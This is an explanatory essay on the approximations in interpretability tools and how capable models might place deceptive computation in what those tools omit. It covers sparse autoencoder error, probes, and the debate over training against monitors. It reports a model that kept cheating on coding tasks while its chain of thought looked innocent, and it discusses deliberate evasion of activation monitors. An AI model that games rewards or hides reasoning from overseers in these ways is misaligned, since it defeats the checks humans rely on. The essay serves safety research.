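# How the approximations inside interpretability tools could be exploited by capable models

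## What interpretability tools compute and what they leave out

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a large language model, but nobody writes the rules the finished model follows. Training leaves those rules spread across billions of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to investigate them. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what each part does, or they can start from a concept, such as deception, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it.

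Both routes usually rely on an approximation. The network's own computation is too large and tangled for a person to follow, so the tool substitutes something simpler for people to read. The approximation leaves something out, which is acceptable for most scientific purposes but matters more when a developer uses the tool as a safety check. A capable model might use the omitted part to carry out the very computation that the check is meant to catch, particularly if something in its training favoured versions of the model that the tool did not flag. How serious this is depends on how much the tools omit and what the omitted part contains.

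### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and updates it layer by layer. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. The running vector that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a standard layer updates the residual stream h twice:

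h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between tokens. For every token, each attention "head" computes weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Its formula is MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Since every component only adds to the stream, the vector at any layer equals the token's initial representation plus everything that earlier components added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additivity as central because it lets researchers split the model's computation into separate contributions.

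Single neurons, each one coordinate of a layer, work badly as units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, and whole layers seem too coarse. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other units in the activations that stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a refusal to answer.

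The leading explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. It works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both active with strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, and a readout along one of them gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer with a few thousand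 dimensions could in principle hold millions of features.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition, and that methods that assume it find readable features even where it is absent. But if the hypothesis is roughly right, a tool that returns one direction per dimension cannot list all the features, and a simple readout of any one feature will pick up traces of others.

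### The tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries. A larger λ gives a shorter description and, other things equal, a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the text that activates it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, prefer to call the entries "latents", because the method has to establish whether they match the model's own features.

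An SAE describes a vector but not how the model produced it. A transcoder has the same sparse form, but it learns to imitate an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can substitute transcoders for the real MLPs to build a replacement model, in which they can trace how one readable entry influences another.

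For a given prompt, researchers usually fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoders missed. The replacement model then reproduces the original exactly, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the transcoders capture the whole computation. Barez and colleagues cite a test on an 18-layer model in which the transcoder outputs fully replaced the real ones, and the top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts. The explanation also doesn't account for the attention patterns, since it takes them as given.

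Circuit methods work on the original model and throw parts of it away. A circuit is the subset of a model's components that is said to carry out one behaviour. To test a set of components S, researchers overwrite its activations with reference values, a form of ablation, and measure the change in some score M, such as the model's preference for the right answer:

effect(S) = M(original run) − M(run with S overwritten)

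One automated method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It overwrites each connection in turn and deletes those whose effect on a chosen score falls below a threshold. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to delete. The remaining connections form the circuit. A deleted connection could still matter under a different score, threshold or set of inputs.

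A low-rank projection keeps the few directions along which activations vary most. Principal component analysis, the standard method, finds them in closed form. With h̄ for the average activation and U for a matrix whose k columns are the chosen directions, the approximation is

ĥ = h̄ + UUᵀ(h − h̄)

and it discards everything in the remaining directions. The selection rule is variance, which need not track what the model uses.

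Of the interpretability tools, the linear probe takes the least compute and is the closest to practical monitoring. It is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. It computes ŷ = g(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a learned direction, b is a learned bias, and g converts the result into a prediction. A binary probe reduces each activation to a single number. If the activation has 4,000 dimensions, changing it along any of the 3,999 directions perpendicular to w does not affect the output. The probe therefore ignores almost all of the vector, which is acceptable for a detector because it only has to separate two classes.

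### Reconstruction plus error

For any tool that rebuilds an activation, one can write

h = ĥ + e

where ĥ is the reconstruction and e, the error term, is whatever remains. The equation is true of good and bad tools alike, since e is by definition h − ĥ. It also covers natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into written text and rebuild it from the text. In the ordinary run of the model, later layers receive all of h, including e. The person using the tool sees only ĥ. For a projection, e is the component in the discarded directions, and for a probe one can take ĥ to be the component along w. Pruned circuits fit less neatly, because they omit connections and not a piece of a vector.

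The usual summary of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E stands for the average over many inputs. A tool that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The squares in this formula make the error look smaller than it is. At an FVE of 0.9, the squared length of the error term is on average 10% of the squared length of the centred activation h − h̄. The tool therefore misses a vector about 32% as long as the centred activation (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). At an FVE of 0.99, the missed vector is still about 10% as long, and at 0.999 about 3%.

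The same quantity can also be pictured as a number of features. Suppose a centred activation is made up of 100 equally strong features in perpendicular directions. Each accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length, so an error term with 10% of the squared length could contain ten of them in full. Real activations are messier, and the measured size of SAE errors varies with the model, the layer and the dictionary. The example shows only that the error term has room for features, not whether it contains anything useful to the model.

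FVE cannot settle that question, because it weights directions by their size and ignores their effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues note published cases in which the directions with the most variance were not the ones that drove behaviour. A more direct check is to replace h with ĥ in the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Barez and colleagues call this measure loss recovery. It is 0 if using ĥ is no better than deleting the activation, and 1 if the predictions are as good as with h. Loss recovery reflects how the model uses the directions as well as their size, but like FVE, it averages over whatever text the researchers chose.

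### Why the error is not simply zero

The computing power required is part of the reason. Barez and colleagues estimate that a full set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, took about 3,844 hours on H100 chips. The number of parameters in such a set grows with the square of the model's depth and the square of its width. Shi and colleagues mention an openly released collection of SAEs whose training used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into GPT-3.

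Unlimited computing power would not remove the error, because the tools also have to be readable. An SAE with two entries for every coordinate of the activation, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, can copy any vector exactly. But about half of the entries would be active on every token, and the copy would be as hard to read as the original. The sparsity penalty on z is meant to prevent this. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that any translation from a network's distributed computation into concepts a person can follow loses information, and that the loss is hard to measure because measuring it properly would require understanding the original.

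### Finding something and ruling it out

How much the omitted part matters depends on what the tool is used for. Suppose researchers find a direction that seems to encode refusal. They can test whether the model refuses more often when they add the direction to the original model's activations, and less often when they remove it. If so, the finding is correct, though it may be incomplete, because the model may also represent refusal in ways the tool missed.

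Concluding that something is absent is much harder, because the conclusion also covers whatever the tool leaves out. Barez and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal methods, so an SAE or a replacement model may reproduce what the original does without reproducing how. The approximation may contain features or circuits that the original lacks, an error that experiments on the original can expose. It may also lack some that the original has. If researchers search a replacement model for a "deception circuit" and find none, they have learned only that the replacement contains none they could recognise, so they cannot conclude that the original is safe.

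This is a logical argument, not evidence that any actual model has deceptive computation outside its approximation. It also applies to probes. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. When both are rare, a simple threshold rule recovers them almost perfectly by treating 1 as a sign that the first is active and −1 as a sign that the second is. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance in either feature, however rare they become. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on information that is easy to recover by other means, and a transformer's MLP layers can readily apply thresholds.

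A search that finds nothing still provides some evidence, and its strength can be calculated. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the search makes no errors in the part it covers. The empty result then lowers the chance from 10% to about 7%. With 90% coverage, it would fall to about 1%. Both figures assume that the circuit's location is unrelated to what the tool covers. If training or selection has pushed the computation towards the omitted part, the same result is weaker evidence, and researchers could not tell this from the result alone.

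## The argument for concern and the kinds of optimization pressure

Pressure towards the omitted part is one step in a longer argument. The full argument has five premises, and different evidence bears on each:

1. Every practical tool omits part of the model's computation.
2. The omitted part affects what the model does.
3. Safety-relevant computation, such as planning to deceive a user, could run in the omitted part at tolerable cost, meaning without much loss of performance on the model's other tasks.
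4. Some pressure pushes that computation into the omitted part.
5. The defender's other checks, such as tests of behaviour or a second tool, do not reveal it.

If all five hold, the tool misses the dangerous computation and so does everything else the developer tries.

Premises 1 and 2 concern existing models, and researchers can measure both. Premise 3 is a claim about what is possible, so a single constructed example would largely establish it. Premise 4 needs a mechanism that puts dangerous computation in the part the tool omits. Without one, dangerous computation would be there only by chance, and a search that found nothing would be as reassuring as the earlier calculation suggested. Premise 5 depends on everything else the developer does, so the same tool could be adequate at one company but not at another.

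### The bacterium example

*Lurking in the Noise*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states the argument most plainly. It describes a hypothetical biologist who wants to sterilise a dangerous bacterium. In the biologist's model, the cell copies DNA into RNA and translates the RNA into proteins, which carry out the cell's functions. The model accounts for about 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and the biologist treats the other 10% as noise. The biologist tests every protein and finds sensors for cold, acid, low oxygen and drying, but none for heat. The biologist also finds that none of the proteins work above 40 °C, and so heats everything to that temperature.

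The bacterium survived and killed the biologist. One of its RNA molecules was folded into a knot that came undone above 40 °C, which let the cell translate it into a protein that set off the heat defences. RNA folding also accounted for the unexplained 10%. It was noise only relative to the biologist's model, and evolution had acted on it as it had on the proteins.

For neural networks, the essay notes that replacement models built from transcoders still need small corrections from the original model, and concludes that "that noise will be optimized." It also gives a geometric version of the claim. If a network packs eight features into three dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°), the pattern of interference depends on which feature sits at which corner. The essay gives the number of distinct arrangements as 8!/16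 = 2,520 and predicts that training will settle on one in which the interference is useful.

The word "optimized" covers two claims here. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that influences the training loss, whether or not any tool represents it. So if the omitted part affects behaviour (premise 2), training will have shaped it. There is some evidence that interference in particular isn't random. Gong, Lai and colleagues (*Signal in the Noise*, ICLR 2026) found that features responding to several seemingly unrelated things recur across model architectures and training regimes, and systematically shape behaviour.

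The essay's stronger claim, that the omitted part of a sufficiently capable model is dangerous, depends on premises 3 and 4, but the essay measures neither in a neural network. The bacterium example gives limited support for premise 3. An RNA sensor took fewer resources than a protein one, but according to the essay, RNA alone can't sense most other conditions, such as acid or drying, so bacteria don't use it for them. Similarly, the omitted part of a network might perform some computations with few resources and be unable to perform others.

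The analogy is even weaker for premise 4. The bacterium evolved its sensor because surviving heat was useful, not to get past biologists. The biologist's model happened not to cover it. A reader also objected that pathogens evolve to exploit hosts and spread, not to kill, and a reply called the point fair. The essay does describe a mechanism aimed at the tool, a kind of pressure the bacterium never faced, but only when it discusses training. If a developer penalises dangerous computation only in the readable part, whatever danger survives will be in the unreadable part.

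### Four sources of pressure

Optimization pressure is any process that selects inputs, weights or behaviour based partly on what an interpretability tool reports. An outsider, a training procedure or the model itself could apply it. Ordinary training does not count because it does not use such a tool, but it can also move computation to places a tool does not read.

An outsider who only chooses the model's inputs cannot alter its weights, but can search for inputs on which the tool's reading does not match the model's behaviour. Such a search exploits gaps that already exist. The error term on a strange input may be far larger than the average FVE suggests, because researchers compute that average on more ordinary text. A developer who discovers such an input can refit the tool with it.

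Training that penalises what a tool reports is more powerful, because it changes the weights and can build computation that did not exist before. Suppose p(h) is a probe's score for deception. The developer can add it to the training loss:

L = L_task + λp(h)

The gradient with respect to the weights θ then contains the term λ(∂p/∂h)(∂h/∂θ). Gradient descent on this term directly lowers the probe's score, whether or not the deception stops. For a linear probe, ∂p/∂h always lies along w, the only direction in h that affects the probe's score.

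The alternative is to use the score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model generates whole responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. For a response y with task reward R(y), the update follows

E[(R(y) − λp) ∇ log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to y. Standard methods treat p as a fixed number, so no derivative of the probe appears. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the version with a gradient through the probe direct pressure and the reward version indirect.

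Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes how indirect pressure can still favour evasion. A model might be able to deceive in a way that triggers an alarm or in a way that goes undetected. The reward won't create undetected deception from nothing, but if it appears by chance, training will make it more frequent. A partial version may also earn some of the reward, and training could then approach undetected deception in stages.

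Developers sometimes apply this kind of pressure by accident. The known cases involve the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which many developers monitor. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of models including Claude Opus 4.6 to the oversight signal used in training. One error went unnoticed for a long time.

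OpenAI had a similar accident, and the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) describes how even this small exposure could matter. If 0.1% of those episodes mentioned a misaligned goal and the grader marked them down, the penalty would affect about 15 in every million training episodes. The model might learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The case is hypothetical, and OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought it unlikely but could not share their reasons.

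Ordinary training changes a model's representations, so a tool fitted before the change may then misread the model. This training isn't aimed at evading the tool, but the tool gives no warning that it is out of date. Training also affects how easily tools can read a behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can test tools on them. It found that how well the tools worked depended strongly on the training method.

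Training against a monitor on one part of a model can also change parts the monitor doesn't cover. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training a model only on whether its outputs look safe can make its written reasoning less revealing. One reason is that a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. The other is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, training reinforces both. The paper also proposes two mitigations. The experiments concern text, but neither mechanism is obviously limited to it.

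A model might also evade a monitor deliberately, even if no training process favoured evasion. It would have to recognise that someone is monitoring it, know something about the monitor, and control its activations well enough to change the reading. It could then alter its activations and behaviour but not, at least directly, its weights. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has made the same point about deliberate evasion in written reasoning, noting that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out. A model has much more obvious control over what it writes than over its activations, so it's an open question how far his point applies to tools that read activations.

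### Selecting among finished models

A developer can also act on a tool's report without training on it. Suppose a company trains 16 versions of a model, runs a deception probe on each and releases the one with the lowest score. Picking one of 16 applies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of selection. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay on evolution, gives the equivalent result for genes. A variant with starting frequency p needs −ln p nats of selection to take over a population, which for p = 1/16 is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits.

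The average shift is smaller than this ceiling. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the same procedure, taking the best of n responses from a model, moves the distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 16 that is 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits.

Four bits of selection can multiply the chance of any property by at most 16, so selection is reassuring only if models that hide deception from the probe are rare to begin with. If one training run in a million produced such a model, the chance of releasing one would be at most 16 in a million. If 5% of runs did, the chance could be as high as 56%, because at least one of the 16 models would probably be hiding something and it might well have the lowest score.

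A training run that penalises the probe's score applies many thousands of gradient steps, each building on the last. No fixed formula converts these steps into bits of selection. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* found that the distance between a model's original and final behaviour, which is the quantity Beirami and colleagues bound, is not a reliable way to compare different optimization methods. But gradient descent can construct a model that no ordinary run would have produced, while selection can only pick from models that already exist.

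Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, turns this difference into odds. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models but only 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects misaligned models to learn to pass, so a pass says nothing and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. If the developer throws away each model that fails and starts again with another idea, Bayes' rule gives

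0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Only 18% of attempts would pass, so getting a model that passes takes five or six full training runs on average. The approach also needs a decent test and a decent supply of good ideas. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that passed would be aligned.

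The penalty calculation assumes that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models unchanged. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes this. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test might reduce that multiplier from 9 to 1 and still be worthwhile if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to, say, 60%. One objection in the discussion of the reply is that the attempts aren't independent, because the same people came up with all the ideas, so each failure is also a reason to expect less of the remaining ones.

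Repetition also weakens the case for selection. Ten rounds of choosing one model in 16, each starting from the previous winner, could apply up to 40 bits of optimization pressure. Developers also use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next, as MacDermott acknowledges, which makes the process less like random draws and more like a directed search.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

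Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on what interpretability tools report about how the model produced it. He would reserve those tools for detecting misbehaviour, because training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

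Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI experiment on chains of thought. Researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used a monitor to penalise any sign of cheating in its written reasoning. This helped at first, and the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, the model kept cheating while its reasoning looked innocent. Mowshowitz argues that fooling the monitor is harder to learn than not cheating, so it takes more optimization.

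However, the setup may have made hiding unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. The model could therefore avoid detection by removing signs of cheating from its reasoning, while still cheating in its actions.

Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect uses. If a monitor exposes a flaw in a training task and the developers fix it, they remove a kind of cheating that the monitor can detect but leave any that it can't. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility but said they had not found evidence of it. Some of this caution appears in industry guidance, at least for written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommended in January 2026 that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

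In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) responded to critics of Goodfire, an interpretability company that was investing in methods for training on model internals. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet knows whether these methods would help or harm, and that it would be a mistake not to find out. Nanda doesn't claim that developers should use them in their most advanced models. Some things that matter for safety may be much easier to specify from a model's internals than from its behaviour, such as whether it did the right thing only because it knew someone was watching. All training also applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow behaviour as a proxy but forbid internals.

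Nanda also argues that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. To simplify, suppose training subtracts a penalty λ from a model's reward whenever a probe detects cheating. Hiding the cheating reduces the reward by c_hide through lost performance, and solving the task honestly reduces it by c_honest. Training then favors hiding only if c_hide is smaller than both λ and c_honest. A probe that can be evaded can therefore still work, as long as honesty is easier to learn than evasion. If no honest solution earns a good reward, c_honest is very large and the probe has to be extremely robust.

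The main objection to this is that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. Bronson Schoen argued to Nanda that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become misleading, and the developer has nothing left to check. Schoen also expected companies to use any useful technique until someone proved that it caused concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

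Nanda replied that interpretability includes many techniques, and some can fail while others keep working. Nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones stop working, and a probe for one concept may fail while probes for other concepts don't. Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose at present, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as the final test.

Nanda is more worried about training against refitted probes than frozen ones. If the probe is frozen, researchers can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Refitting it every hundred steps during training pushes the model to represent the concept in a way that no probe can read. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning might be worse than a gradient through a single probe, because the evasion it produced would carry over to more probes. Nanda had guessed the reverse, and wanted experiments to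 settle it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), an example of this kind of research, built probes, steering vectors and banks of features for each of five writing styles and used them in several training procedures. Writing style is a fairly harmless place to start, but that also makes it a weak guide to what would happen with deception.

Other writers have proposed conditions under which training on internals would be acceptable. Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, unless interpretability becomes so complete that no problematic thoughts would escape detection, but defends research on systems that keep beliefs and desires separate. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a reward signal can depend on what a person believes, as in compassion for a distant friend, but learning from that signal mainly changes the person's desires rather than those beliefs. *Don't you mean the most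 conditionally forbidden technique* proposes training against the tools only once, at the end, because repeatedly removing what they catch and then training for capability would produce behaviour that they miss. A single round can still contain many gradient steps, so this limits the pressure less than it may appear to.

In July 2026, after Goodfire announced a training platform and described using probes as rewards on it, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argued for a narrower rule, under which developers train on some measures and keep others, uncorrelated with the first, in reserve. It argued that probes suit this rule better than chain-of-thought monitors because researchers can hold back probes fitted to other data or layers.

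MacDermott's numbers show how much it matters that the tests are uncorrelated. Two unspoiled tests of the same quality, with independent mistakes, would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If training on one makes it useless, the other alone still gives 50%. But if the evasion learned in training also fools the second test, the chance falls back to 10%. The correlation is hard to measure beforehand, because two monitors can share blind spots or start to fail together only after one of them is used in training.

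## What sparse autoencoders omit

SAEs are the easiest tools for testing the first two premises, that tools omit part of a model's computation and that the omitted part affects behaviour. Hundreds are public, and anyone with the model can compute the error term e = h − ĥ for any input and check how the model behaves without it.

### What the training loss makes cheap to drop

An SAE does not drop parts of an activation at random. Because its training loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, counts activity as well as error, training leaves out whatever would cost more in activity than it saves in error. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activation, always in the same direction, on a fraction p of tokens, and nothing else overlaps with it. Without a dictionary entry for the feature, each occurrence adds a² to the loss. With a unit-length entry, the loss is lowest when the entry takes the value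 a − λ/2, and each occurrence then adds λa − λ²/4. Averaged over all tokens, the entry saves

p(a − λ/2)²

provided that a is larger than λ/2. If the dictionary is too small to hold everything, training will tend to spend its entries on the features with the largest savings.

This competition favors common features over rare ones. For small λ, representing a feature of length 1 that occurs on one token in 100 lowers the average loss by about 0.01, while representing one that is ten times as long but occurs on one token in a million lowers it by about 0.0001. Representing a weak feature, one shorter than λ/2, doesn't lower the loss at all, however common the feature is. The formula has no term for a feature's effect on the model's output, so the SAE can drop a weak feature that determines whether the model lies as easily as one that has no effect. Even when a feature has its own entry, the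 SAE reconstructs it too short by λ/2, which Shi and colleagues list among the sources of SAE error.

The sparsity penalty also falls more heavily on features that need several dimensions. If a feature spreads its length evenly over k perpendicular directions and each direction needs its own entry, representing it reduces the loss by p(a − √k·λ/2)². With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the entry for a one-directional feature removes 81% of the loss from omitting it. If the same length is spread over 100 directions, representing it doesn't reduce the loss at all. Dense structure, which is active in many directions on most tokens, has the same problem. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit, keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that TopK SAEs had high reconstruction error on artificial concepts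 with more dimensions than the SAE had active entries. Designs without that limit instead responded poorly to concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest.

Here p is the frequency in the SAE's training text, which may differ from the text the model processes in use. For example, a model's plans to mislead an evaluator might be very rare in a sample of web pages. The choice of training text seems to matter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and found that those trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on clinical text than general-purpose ones did.

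It is hard to check which features an SAE has missed in a language model, because nobody has the full list. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using artificial activations built from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE had 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Real features are probably not arranged at random, so these percentages may not carry over to language models, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

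### The size and structure of the error

The most detailed study of the error term in real models is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025). They ran about 247,000 activations from ordinary text through public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and measured how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict. If an SAE completely ignored some set of directions, its error in those directions would be a fixed projection of the activation, which a linear function could predict perfectly. Accidental errors would be much less predictable.

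The regressions, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on the rest, explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The SAEs therefore systematically missed some directions. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Larger dictionaries did reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. For SAEs with about 60 active entries at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

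1 − FVE ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of entries in the dictionary. This gives about 31% unexplained with 16,000 entries and 22% with a million. Even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6%, which corresponds to an error vector about 43% as long as the centred activation. The limit is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, and it applies to this type of SAE at this level of sparsity. Other methods might do better.

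Larger dictionaries mostly reduced the linearly predictable part of the error. The rest of the error stayed at about 12% of the activation's variance, at least in the middle layers. Allowing more active entries reduced it, but that also makes the description harder to read.

The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error may have different origins. An appendix to the preprint of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that the predictable part consists mostly of dense structure and features the SAE has not yet learned, while the SAE itself introduces most of the unpredictable part. If an SAE activates the wrong entry, the reconstruction ĥ contains a vector that the model never computed, and the error e contains the same vector with the opposite sign. Some evidence for this explanation comes from new SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on each part of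 the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is modest, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the error term overstates how much of the model's own computation is missing from the reconstruction.

The usual score can also err in the opposite direction. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that because of these values a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance, and an SAE that reproduces this one direction gets an excellent FVE. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share of everything else is approximately

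(1 − FVE) / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 99.96%. But only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction, so the 0.037% that the SAEs missed was equivalent to a third of the variance outside that direction. Qwen was the extreme case, and these SAEs were trained on only five million tokens. In Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported unexplained share. This discrepancy is much smaller, but it still makes a reported FVE hard to interpret without knowing w.

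### Whether the error affects behaviour

To test whether SAE error affects what the model does, Engels and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and then added back one part of the error at a time. Adding back either the predictable or the unpredictable part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The damage in this test doesn't show that the model was using what the SAE missed, because replacing h with ĥ also inserts whatever the SAE wrongly added. One control is to move the activation the same distance in a random direction. Researchers tried this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, using two million tokens, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed (the KL divergence). SAE reconstructions of the residual stream changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same length. For attention-layer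 outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Correcting the length of the reconstruction did not remove the gap, and the gap was no larger for rare tokens.

SAE errors were described as "pathological" because of this result, but a random direction was a lenient comparison. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only 1/√768, or about 4%, of its length along any particular direction that later layers read. Most of the disturbance is therefore in directions that barely affect the model. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in follow-up work that used the difference between two real activations as the direction of the disturbance. SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually destructive, but they affect the model about as much as real differences between activations do. This is still evidence for premise 2, because it means the errors do not lie mainly in directions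 the model ignores.

Circuits allow a more specific test, because they show which behaviour depends on the error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and treated both the SAE entries and the error terms as nodes in the computation. They then looked for the nodes that the model uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" and not "do". For a circuit C they computed

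faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node overwritten by its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

In circuits built from SAEs, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But these circuits included error terms, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP error terms did less harm. Better SAEs generally shifted some of the effect from error nodes to readable ones. Circuits built from transcoders have similar error nodes.

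Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test. When they removed a few important SAE features and left every error term in place, the model could no longer do verb agreement. The error terms were necessary for the task but not sufficient. A model would need more than the error terms to hide a whole behaviour from an SAE.

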